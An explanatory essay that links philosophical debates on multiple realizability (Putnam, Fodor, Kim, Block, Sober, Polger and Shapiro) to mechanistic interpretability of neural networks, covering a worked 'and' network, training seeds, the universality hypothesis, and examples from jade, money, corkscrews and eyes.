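# Multiple realizability and functional reduction in neural networks: when many low-level states count as one high-level variable

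## Neural networks, training runs and three ways of having many realizers

A higher-level kind is multiply realizable if its realizers can belong to different lower-level kinds. A realizer is a lower-level state or mechanism that plays the role by which we identify the higher-level kind. The idea entered philosophy in the 1960s through arguments about minds. A human and an octopus can presumably both be in pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that it is hard to identify pain with any one kind of neural state.

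A similar puzzle has come up in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks work inside. Researchers often explain a network of thousands or billions of numbers by a short algorithm with a handful of variables. Many settings of those numbers then correspond to one value of a variable, and many separately trained networks may correspond to one algorithm. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what such many-to-one relations show.

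### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by its own weight and adds up the results. In most networks, it then applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The weights stay fixed while the network runs. A neuron's output is called its activation, and it changes from input to input.

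Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to write out. Their network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons (hidden because they sit between input and output) and no nonlinear rule:

h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

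h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

An output above zero counts as True and any other output as False. The four possible inputs give these activations:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

A researcher can also intervene on such a network by overwriting an activation and letting the rest of the computation run. If the input is (0, 1) and the researcher sets h₁ to 1.34, the output rises to 0.48 and the answer changes to True. Much of the evidence in mechanistic interpretability comes from interventions of this kind.

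Most of today's language models are transformers, a more elaborate design. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, so at any depth the list is the sum of the starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared channel between the network's components.

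Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks do the adding. An attention head works across positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other available tokens and brings over information from them in those proportions. An MLP block works on each position separately, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by the neurons of a language model.

Single neurons are often poor units of interpretation because many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to one concept and influence related behaviour. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour.

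### Architectures, seeds and fine-tunes

The designers of a large network choose its architecture, which includes the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer, the width of the residual stream and how the parts connect. GPT-2-small, for instance, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 124 million parameters (the weights and a few other adjustable numbers). Training, rather than the designers, sets the weights. It starts from random values and changes them in small steps to improve the network's outputs on example data.

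Chance enters this process in at least two places, the starting weights and the order of the training data. The software generates these random choices from a number called the seed. Repeating a run with the same seed, code and data should, in principle, give the same result, so researchers can get a new run by changing only the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of language models for studying the effect of changing the seed. The collection covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Every run took 143,000 training steps and used the same body of text, so runs of the same size differ only in their random choices.

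A fine-tune is a network trained further after its main training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two fine-tunes of one base model share most of their training history, unlike two runs from different seeds, which start from unrelated weights.

Runs from different seeds often reach similar performance, but they may not learn the same components. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. Comparing the weights number by number will not answer this, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In the "and" network, this would mean exchanging the formulas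 for h₁ and h₂. A layer of ten neurons allows more than three and a half million such orderings, so the weights of two networks can look entirely different when only the numbering of their neurons differs.

### Realization

The usual everyday example is a mousetrap, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* entry contrasts with a diamond. A mousetrap only has to be able to catch or kill mice, so it can be a spring-driven bar on a wooden board, adhesive, a box or poison. A diamond has to be a carbon crystal with a certain structure, and a stone made of something else is not a diamond even if it is just as hard and clear.

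Baysan (2015), in *Realization relations in metaphysics*, describes the general pattern, which is one of several relations that philosophers call realization. For a role R, the higher-level property is the property of having some property that occupies R, and any property that occupies R realizes it. For mousetraps, R is catching or killing mice. Functionalists about the mind hold that pain works the same way. Its role is roughly to arise from injury and to lead to distress, avoidance and the wish for relief, and whatever occupies that role in a creature realizes pain in that creature.

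Pain or memory is multiply realizable if it could have realizers of different kinds, and multiply realized if it actually does. Polger (2024) gives examples of both in *Multiple Realizability*. Memory is plausibly a case of actual multiple realization, because humans have memories by virtue of the hippocampus and bees by virtue of their mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. A silicon chip that stores a person's memories is, for now, only a possible case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry, different groups of philosophers have focused on the two claims. Metaphysicians mostly needed only the possibility, because if pain were identical with a certain brain state, it would be necessarily identical with it, and a single possible exception would refute that. Philosophers closer to the cognitive sciences looked for actual instances.

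The possibility of multiple realization is easy to show in neural networks, because a programmer can write down several sets of weights that compute "and" in different ways. Whether ordinary training produces realizers of different kinds is a more interesting question, and an empirical one. Polger's definition also requires the realizers to be *relevantly* different. Painting a mousetrap green does not create a new way of catching mice, and renumbering the neurons in a layer does not seem to create a new way of computing a function.

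### Three many-to-one relations

At least three relations in neural networks deserve the name "many-to-one", and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for another.

Many states of a single network can count as one value of a variable. In the "and" network, outputs of −1.80, −1.20 and −0.52 all count as False, because the realizer set of False contains every output of zero or less. The alignment map is the function that assigns low-level states to high-level values. Geiger and colleagues point out that the map for the output follows from how people use the network. For variables in the middle of the computation, researchers have to find a map and test it by experiment. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as giving a high-level causal explanation that is consistent with the system's low-level causal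 structure. The map may group many low-level variables under one high-level variable and leave out others, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls "forgotten".

This relation is almost trivial, because any description coarser than the raw numbers groups states together. The values −1.80 and −1.20 are two points on one scale, hardly two kinds of mechanism. Multiple realization in the strong sense requires more than a large set of realizers.

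Different groups of components in one network can also produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("which country?"). In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France in this example) to the correct one (Paris). In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause this switch without the other.

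The two subsets have the same effect under intervention. This doesn't show that they work in the same way, or that the model depends on both when nobody intervenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a closely related suggestion that Terence Horgan made in 1993, that a mental state might have radically different neural realizers even within one person at one moment. Horgan added that nobody knew whether this was so. In a language model, a researcher can at least check the subsets one by one, since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets.

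Finally, many trained networks can carry out the same algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on tasks such as finding the single reshuffle of five objects that has the same result as two given reshuffles done one after the other. They concluded that networks with different seeds and architectures all represent the reshuffles as matrices (square grids of numbers), multiply the matrices, and get the answer from the product, though the choice of matrices varies between networks. Of the three ways, this is the closest to the case of the human and the octopus, because it compares separate systems with separate histories.

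The three do not always occur together. A thousand exact copies of the "and" network would not differ from one another, but each would still count many outputs as False. And if one model contains two neuron groups that can each switch an answer, we still know little about whether a second model contains either.

### The universality hypothesis

In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues divide it into two forms. In the strong form, all networks with similar training develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states the strong form more ambitiously, as the claim that networks gravitate towards a set of fundamental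 computational motifs as they learn.

Barez and colleagues make almost the same distinction. They define weak universality as convergence in algorithms or recurring computational patterns, and strong universality as convergence in internal representations. But they count recurring features and circuits as support for the weak form, while Chughtai and colleagues word the strong form so that it predicts them. It is safest to use "weak" for convergence in algorithms and "strong" for convergence in internal representations, and to check which of these an experiment compared when someone reports evidence of "universality".

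*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) makes a finer division into four levels at which two networks might agree. They might give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information (such as the position of a word in the text), or have individual components, down to single neurons, that do the same specialised job. Agreement in outputs does not guarantee agreement at the other levels.

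Weak universality without strong universality looks like multiple realization, since different networks implement the same algorithm with different representations. However, someone could reply that these representations are variants of one kind. If strong universality held, the algorithm would have many instances but one kind of realizer, much as all water is H₂O. If even weak universality failed, the networks might have nothing in common beyond their behaviour. Barez and colleagues judge weak universality to be better supported. They report that the case for strong universality rests mainly on results from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

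Chughtai and colleagues note that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small networks, which they can analyze completely, should carry over to the large ones people use. If it fails, researchers would do better to build automated methods and apply them directly to the large models.

### Difference and autonomy

The realizers in a supposed case of multiple realizability may not differ in a way that matters. They may differ only in numbering or only in degree. If they differ in how they produce the result, though, they could behave differently on untested inputs.

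Even if they do differ, the question remains whether the higher-level description is independent of the lower-level one. Jerry Fodor argued that it is, and that this makes sciences such as psychology autonomous. Jaegwon Kim replied that each kind of realizing structure needs its own local reduction. "Autonomy" can mean two things. Ontological autonomy is the claim that higher-level kinds are not identical with any lower-level kinds. Methodological autonomy is the claim that scientists can and should study the higher level without studying what realizes it. Polger reports that the strongest versions also include the methodological claim, holding that cognitive science neither can nor should look to neuroscience for guidance. Someone could accept the ontological claim and still reject the methodological one.

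For a neural network, autonomy would mean that the algorithm can be studied in its own right, whatever the weights are like. A local reduction would explain how the weights of one network, or one family of networks, implement the algorithm, but the explanation might not apply to other networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns against assuming that the lowest level is the real one. Mechanisms in biology span many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, and no single level is the uniquely mechanistic one. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a finding about one model will apply to others. A researcher who finds that a certain internal state precedes deceptive answers in one model still needs to know whether to look for the same state in another model or start the search again.

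## Money, pain and jade: Fodor's argument for autonomy and Kim's for local reduction

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes. Hilary Putnam attacked the proposal in a 1967 paper, "Psychological Predicates". *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) quotes his account of what it would take for pain to be one physical-chemical state. Mammal, reptile and octopus brains would all have to be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain could have a brain capable of it. The theory also covered every other mental state, so a single state that mammals and octopuses share but realize differently, perhaps hunger, would refute it. The argument therefore rests on the premise that some mental kinds are multiply realizable, which Putnam meant as an empirical claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of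 Philosophy, he supported the premise with general facts about how animals differ and evolve, without comparing the mechanisms of pain in any two species.

### Gresham's law and the list of realizers

Jerry Fodor extended this argument from minds to the sciences in general. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives a kitchen example of the sort of reduction Fodor opposed. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' law from the laws of chemistry.

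Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, states the general pattern. A special science is any science other than basic physics. Let S₁ and S₂ be kinds of event in a special science, let P₁ and P₂ be kinds of event in physics, and read the single arrow as "brings about". A reduction then consists of these laws:

Law of the special science: S₁ → S₂

Bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂

Law of physics: P₁ → P₂

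Fodor accepted that every particular payment or pain is some physical event, a view he called token physicalism. He doubted that there are bridge laws, which would match a kind of event in economics or psychology with a kind of event in physics.

Fodor used "kind" to mean, roughly, whatever a science mentions in its laws. Many events are cases of something moving to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law applies to them for that reason, so they do not form a kind. Fodor admitted that this definition explains one unclear notion by another, since people who disagree about kinds will probably also disagree about laws.

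Fodor's main example is Gresham's law. As *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) states it, if two sorts of money have the same face value but different intrinsic values, people hoard the more valuable sort and it drops out of circulation. The law supposedly explains why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when the economy was filling up with paper money. Fodor's first premise is that special sciences contain useful generalizations like this one, which would also hold in cases that never arise. His second is that the events they cover may have nothing interesting in common physically. For example, one person hands over a string of wampum (shell beads), another hands over a dollar bill, and a third signs a cheque. Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if all possible monetary exchanges belonged to one physical kind.

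A reductionist could replace the single physical kind with a disjunction, a list on which a monetary exchange is an event of type P₁, or P₂, or P₃, and so on. Fodor allowed that such a list might be accurate, and that physical laws might connect each item on it with some item on a matching list for S₂. His third premise is that the list as a whole is still not a physical kind, and that a sentence connecting the two lists is not a law. He gave the example of two unrelated laws, that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat. It follows logically that if there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there will be either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. Fodor didn't think this was a third law. He granted that someone could insist it was, but then we could no longer say that a science's kinds are the ones its laws mention. He knew of no better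 account of kinds.

Fodor also used the lists to explain why special-science laws have exceptions. Suppose one realizer of S₁ has no lawful connection with any realizer of S₂. When that realizer occurs, S₁ occurs but S₂ may not, even though no law of physics has failed. Economists could avoid such exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they could make no general statements about money.

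Fodor concluded that special sciences exist because of the way the world is put together, and would exist even if particles were big enough to watch. This is a claim of ontological autonomy. He was less committed to methodological autonomy than his reputation suggests. He did describe university departments of psychobiology as a gamble on finding bridge laws. But he also thought the main point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to special-science laws, and he expected such explanations to exist.

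Fodor acknowledged that these reasons were not conclusive, because whether kinds in the special sciences line up with physical kinds is an empirical question. Monetary kinds almost certainly do not, so if we accept his account of laws and kinds, economics does not reduce to physics in the strict sense. For psychology he had less evidence. He could say that there were no firm data for any but the coarsest correspondences between psychological and neurological states, and that it was "entirely possible" that nervous systems reach the same psychological end by many neurological means. Whether they actually do is a further question, and philosophers later asked [how to test whether two realizers really differ](#).

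### Jade and projectible kinds

Kim accepted that pain has many realizers but disputed what other philosophers inferred from this. Putnam had dismissed the disjunction of realizers in one sentence, and Fodor had called it "wildly disjunctive". Kim objected that neither had explained what is wrong with such a disjunction. His own explanation is that it is not projectible, meaning that observed instances do not support conclusions about unobserved ones.

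Kim uses the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose we have examined millions of pieces of jade and every one was green. "Jade is green" seems well confirmed. We then check the records and find that every piece was jadeite. We now have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so we should stop regarding "Jade is green" as well confirmed, although every sample fits it.

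Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, restates the reasoning with a medical example. In it, there are 50,000 records of people with arthritis whom ibuprofen has helped, and no contrary cases. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If that disjunction were projectible, the records would confirm that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus. This would imply that it helps people with lupus, but the records contain no information about lupus.

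Kim objected to sampling one realizer and drawing conclusions about another, not to the word "or" as such. How serious the problem is depends on how similar the two realizers are, which is an empirical matter. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but African emeralds can still tell us about the others because we believe that they are similar in the relevant way. Claims about jade can also be confirmed, since a collection with plenty of both minerals would support "jade is green" by supporting it for each.

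In reply to Fodor, Kim imagined that pain has three possible realizers: Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles and Nm in Martians. By the laws of nature, a creature is then in pain exactly when it has Nh, Nr or Nm. Kim asked why pain should be a kind if this disjunction is too mixed to be one. Functionalists find this especially hard to answer, because if only these three properties fill the role of pain, then on their view being in pain is just having one of the three.

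This leaves the antireductionist with a dilemma. If pain and the disjunction are both kinds, a bridge law can connect them and Fodor's objection to reduction fails. If neither is a kind, a science of pain has no laws about pain in general to discover. Kim favoured the second option. If psychologists established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, this would be because of how human brains are wired, and Kim saw no reason to expect the same effect in Martians with different wiring.

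### The causal inheritance principle

A second argument, about causal powers, reaches the same result. According to Kim's causal inheritance principle, when a physical state realizes a mental property on some occasion, that instance of the mental property has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. If Nh realizes my neighbour's pain this morning, the pain can do whatever Nh can do and nothing more. Kim argued that anyone who denies this must accept higher-level causal powers that have no lower-level explanation. The principle applies only to individual instances, and does not equate the causal powers of pain in general with those of any one physical property.

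Kim added that sciences group things into kinds by their causal powers. If Nh, Nr and Nm have different causal powers, then instances of pain with different realizers also have different powers and so belong to different scientific kinds.

Someone could accept both principles and still resist the conclusion. All realizers of pain share at least the causes and effects that make them realizers of pain. Fodor made a similar point in 1974, when he wrote that neurologically different events need only be alike in the properties psychologists use to classify them. So a physical difference between two realizers does not settle whether they differ in the effects a psychologist studies. Kim's argument holds for effects that depend on the differences between realizers, and identifying those effects requires research on the realizers.

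### Reduction for one species at a time

David Lewis had suggested in 1969 that mental states could be multiply realizable and still be identical to physical states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point with a lottery. The statements "there is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent, but they can all be true if each week has one winning number and 03 and 61 won in different weeks. Similarly, pain could be one physical state in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs.

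Later reductionists often cited temperature. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, it is their mean maximal kinetic energy. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists nevertheless treat the reduction of thermodynamics as a success, and it is hard to see why psychologists should meet a stricter standard.

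Kim built on the same idea with local bridge laws, each restricted to a species or structure type S. Under such a law, a member of S is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P. A psychological theory is locally reduced for S if the laws of the underlying science, together with these bridge laws, imply the theory's laws for members of S. A psychology that was true of humans, reptiles and Martians would have three local reductions, each with a different physical explanation.

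In two later books, *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim replaced the bridge laws with functional reduction, which has three steps:

1. Define the property by its causal role. A gene, for example, is whatever passes on heritable characteristics.
2. Find what fills the role in the systems under study. In the organisms that biologists have examined, DNA does.
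3. Explain how it does so. Molecular biologists describe how cells copy DNA and use it to make proteins.

A bridge law links two things without explaining why they go together. Functional reduction explains the link, because once we know that a state fills the role of pain in humans, it follows from the definition that a human in that state is in pain. The first step is mostly conceptual, while the other two are empirical, and researchers have to repeat them wherever the realizer changes. Kim did not think the first step was always possible. In his 2005 book, he argued that beliefs and desires can be defined by their roles but that the way pain feels cannot.

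Brains differ between people, and one person's brain changes with age and injury, so a reduction might have to be local to one person at one time. Kim replied that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to most members of a species and probably have good reason to expect them. If they turned out to be wrong, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology. This seems right as a point of metaphysics. But a reduction that holds for only one person at one time gives no guidance about anyone else, and Kim conceded that the research might then no longer be worth doing.

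Block had also asked what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Kim answered that they share the pattern of causes and effects that defines pain, and that a functionalist has no other answer to give. As for pain itself, he thought we could say either that it is a disjunctive physical property or that "pain" expresses a useful concept to which no single property corresponds. On the second view, there are still pains, just as there are still pieces of jade, and human psychology is still a respectable science. Kim called this "a troubling set of choices" and advocated neither.

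### Fodor's answer

One of Fodor's replies in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997) was that pain is not like jade. As Block reports it, jade is a closed disjunction, because only the substances that are actually jade could be jade in any possible world. Pain is an open disjunction because silicon creatures could be in pain even if none actually are, so no list of the actual realizers can include everything that pain could be.

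The distinction is real, but it may not help Fodor. Block, writing in the same volume, thought it strengthened Kim's argument. If we can't project from jadeite to nephrite, we have even less reason to project from known realizers to an open-ended set of unknown ones.

Fodor's other reply was that special-science laws do hold, whatever philosophers say about them. Loewer quotes him as saying that the existence of the special sciences is evidence of reliable higher-level regularities, which typically have heterogeneous mechanisms underneath. Fodor could not say why countless different movements of particles should converge on such regularities, and admitted, "I don't even know how to think about why."

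This reply is strongest where scientists have already studied several kinds of realizer. Economists have studied coins, notes and electronic transfers, and a generalization that holds for all three has passed the test that "jade is green" failed. The reply is much weaker in psychology, because Kim can say that psychologists have mostly studied humans and that local reduction would lead us to expect their success.

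Loewer distinguishes two things that Fodor might mean by autonomy. On the weaker reading, special sciences have their own concepts, methods and evidence, but the facts and laws of physics fix which special-science laws hold. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics makes them true. On the stronger reading, which regularities are special-science laws is a further fact about the world that physics does not fix. Loewer thinks that Fodor held the stronger view and finds it immensely implausible. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, also denies that autonomy is mysterious, but accepts that it exists. On this account, nerve signals really are autonomous from the movements of individual ions across a neuron's membrane, and this autonomy can be explained reductively.

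### Block on what realizers have in common

Block questioned Fodor and Kim's shared assumption that the realizers of a mental property are completely heterogeneous. His "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real teacup has too little structure to do either. Block also guessed that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think.

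Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also produce similarities. An eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough. Eyes that evolved separately may therefore have much in common, including features that selection did not favour for their own sake.

Block accordingly separated two sorts of property. Design properties come from selection, learning or design working within these natural limits, and we can expect them to carry over from one realizer to another. His best example is the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on generalization. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond to similar ones, with a probability that falls roughly exponentially with their distance from the original in an abstract psychological space. Shepard found this in pigeons looking at colours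 and in people listening to Morse code, and showed that, under some simple assumptions about a creature's environment, a good engineer would build it to generalize this way.

Realization properties are quirks of one particular mechanism. During the Second World War, US Air Force dentists noticed that pilots in unpressurized planes felt pains that went back to dental work done without local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other in the sensory cortex. We have little reason to expect either effect in a creature with a different nervous system, unless we and that creature inherited it from a common ancestor.

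Whether pain is a kind therefore depends on what we want to project, and is a matter of degree. Block applied this even to jade. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, and there are a limited number of ways to make a stone with that appearance, so green jadeite gives us at least a little reason to expect green nephrite. This lets the antireductionist avoid Kim's dilemma, because whether something is a kind no longer has a yes-or-no answer, but it does not save Fodor's position as he stated it. Block concluded that if reduction depends on an all-or-nothing notion of a kind, there is no fact of the matter about whether psychology reduces.

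We can also easily misjudge which group a property belongs to. For example, selection might not favour distracting pain in every creature. Distraction makes an animal attend to its injury, but a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle. Block admitted that we do not know how strong the natural limits on realizers are, and therefore how far Kim is right. His argument replaces a dispute about kinds with an empirical question about particular properties, and Shepard's curves settle that question for only one of them.

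### Breadth, depth and the word "or"

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, asked why multiple realizability should stop a lower-level science from explaining what a higher-level one explains. He began with Putnam's 1975 example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the sizes and shapes explain this and that a description of every particle in the peg would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The explanation by shape is more general because it applies to pegs of any rigid material.

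Sober agreed that the higher-level explanation was more general but denied that this made it objectively better. Scientists want both breadth, which comes from describing what many cases share, and depth, which comes from detail about how each case works. Which to prefer on a given occasion is a matter of taste or interest. The particle description may tell us more than we wanted to know, but it isn't irrelevant the way the peg's colour is.

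Smoking makes the value of detail clearer. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains exactly one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then a weighted average:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) · Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) · Pr(A₂ | smoking)

Suppose the risk is 30% with A₁ and 10% with A₂. If half of smokers inhale A₁ and half inhale A₂, the overall risk is 20%. If 90% inhale A₁ and the rest inhale A₂, it is 28%, although neither chemical has become more dangerous. The higher-level figure is correct for the population it came from, but applying it to another population requires knowing the mix of realizers there. Sober added that the two chemicals might cause different tumours that respond to different treatments.

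He then turned to Fodor's claim about laws. Let P and Q be higher-level properties with realizers A₁, A₂ and so on for P, and B₁, B₂ and so on for Q. A reductionist can argue as follows:

1. If A₁ then B₁, if A₂ then B₂, and so on.
2. So if A₁ or A₂ or …, then B₁ or B₂ or ….
3. P occurs exactly when A₁ or A₂ or … does.
4. Q occurs exactly when B₁ or B₂ or … does.
5. So if P then Q.

The argument is valid, and Fodor did not deny that its premises could be true. He objected that lines 2 to 4 are not laws because they are disjunctive. Sober saw no reason why this would prevent the derivation from explaining the higher-level law. He also noted that Fodor had defended the ban on disjunctive laws by pointing to the undesirable consequences of giving it up, which are a reason to hope that the ban is correct but not evidence that it is.

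An open-ended list of realizers would be a more serious obstacle, because it would make lines 3 and 4 false. But as Sober pointed out, the obstacle would then be the open-endedness rather than the number of realizers. If the list is open only because we haven't finished it, the derivation may still be possible in principle. Sober's argument therefore succeeds against the claim that multiple realizability by itself rules out reduction. Whether anyone can supply the premises for a given science is an empirical question, and often no one can today.

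Butterfield (2012) uses a definition from logic in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*. A higher-level theory is a definitional extension of a lower-level one if we can add a definition of each higher-level term to the lower-level theory and then prove every claim of the higher-level theory. These definitions can specify causal roles. Padlocks with keys and padlocks with combinations are locked in different ways, but we can define "locked" so that it covers both. Butterfield therefore sees no need for a new account of reduction for such definitions.

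Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 account of reduction most of these philosophers had in mind, required more than deduction. The lower-level side of each definition also had to play a role in the lower-level theory, which excludes a very mixed disjunction. Butterfield follows Sober in rejecting this requirement. To that extent, he and Fodor disagree about what to call "reduction", and no discovery about brains or money would settle the disagreement. But Butterfield does not count a case as reduction if the definition would need an infinitely long list of realizers, even though the lower-level facts may still determine the higher-level ones.

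Butterfield still sees a need for higher-level sciences. What makes a cockroach fit, in the biologist's sense, is very different from what makes a daffodil fit, so the realizers of fitness are at least as varied as those of pain. Yet there are general truths about fitness, and biologists need the theory of natural selection to state and explain them. Separate theories of cockroaches and daffodils would not be enough.

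## Corkscrews, eyes and brain areas: when a difference counts as multiple realization

Fodor and Kim disagreed about what follows from multiple realization, but both were willing to assume that pain has realizers of different kinds. Lawrence Shapiro questioned that assumption in a 2000 paper, using corkscrews as his main example. A red corkscrew and a blue one do not count as different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Shapiro thought the same of steel and aluminium, because "they are identical" relative to the properties that make them suitable for the job (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

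Corkscrews that pull the cork in different ways do count as distinct realizers. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two levers that the user presses down. Fang (2018) explains in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* that two realizers are distinct only if they differ in properties that affect how they contribute to the capacity in question.

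Shapiro drew a dilemma from this rule. If two things that do the same job share most of the properties that matter for it, they are not different realizers. If they share few, hardly any generalizations will be true of both, apart from "numbingly dull" ones such as that mousetraps can catch mice, so a science has little reason to group them together. Kenneth Aizawa replied in 2013 that differences in the properties that produce a higher-level property can compensate for each other, leaving the higher-level property exactly the same. For example, a 3 by 4 rectangle and a 2 by 6 rectangle differ in both length and width but have the same area.

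### Four conditions

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later replaced the rule with a set of conditions. According to Polger and Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), things of types A and B are multiple realizers of some kind if they meet all four:

1. Sameness: As and Bs belong to the same kind in one system of classification, S₁.
2. Difference: they belong to different kinds in another system, S₂.
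3. Relevance: the factors that separate them in S₂ are among those that put them together in S₁.
4. Size: the difference in S₂ is distinct from the variation we find anyway among members of one kind in S₁.

The short names for the conditions are added here. Polger and Shapiro explain in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) that an hourglass and a wristwatch fail on sameness because an hourglass is not enough like a watch. Corkscrews with different-coloured handles fail on relevance. If one handle is slightly longer than the other, the difference is relevant, since a lever needs some length, but it is too small to make two kinds. The waiter's and winged corkscrews meet all four conditions. They differ in their lever mechanism, which is also what makes each of them a corkscrew.

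It can be hard to say which condition a case fails. Levin (2016), reviewing *The Multiple Realization Book*, explains that steel and aluminium corkscrews do not count as multiple realization because corkscrews of either design can be made of either metal, which sounds like an appeal to the size condition. Fang agrees that they do not count, but uses them to illustrate the relevance condition. Fang accepts the conditions but argues that more cases in biology meet them than Polger and Shapiro suppose.

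### Three comparisons of eyes

Insects have compound eyes, made of many small units that each take in light from a slightly different direction. Mammals have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto the retina. According to Godman, in another review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro accept this pair as a natural case of multiple realization. Both organs count as eyes when classified by function, but as different organs when classified by anatomy. They differ in their optics, which each eye uses to pick up the layout of a scene. They also differ far more from each other than any two mammals' eyes do.

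People with normal three-colour vision have slightly different versions of the light-sensitive proteins in their retinas, and Aizawa and Carl Gillett offered these proteins as an example of multiple realization. Polger and Shapiro reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that the proteins vary only as people with this kind of vision vary anyway. The differences are therefore too small to count as multiple realization.

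Octopus and primate eyes may not be a case of multiple realization, because they may not have the same function. Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that they have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. Their functions are similar, but an argument against identifying mental states with brain states needs a function that is the same in both animals.

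Whether a difference counts as multiple realization can also depend on which feature we compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shapiro and Polger had refused in 2012 to count camera and compound eyes as a case when discussing their light-sensitive chemicals. On a coarse description, the two eyes do the same thing in the same way, while on a finer one they respond to different ranges of wavelengths and so do different things. If this account is right, the two eyes count as multiple realization when we compare their optics but not when we compare their chemistry.

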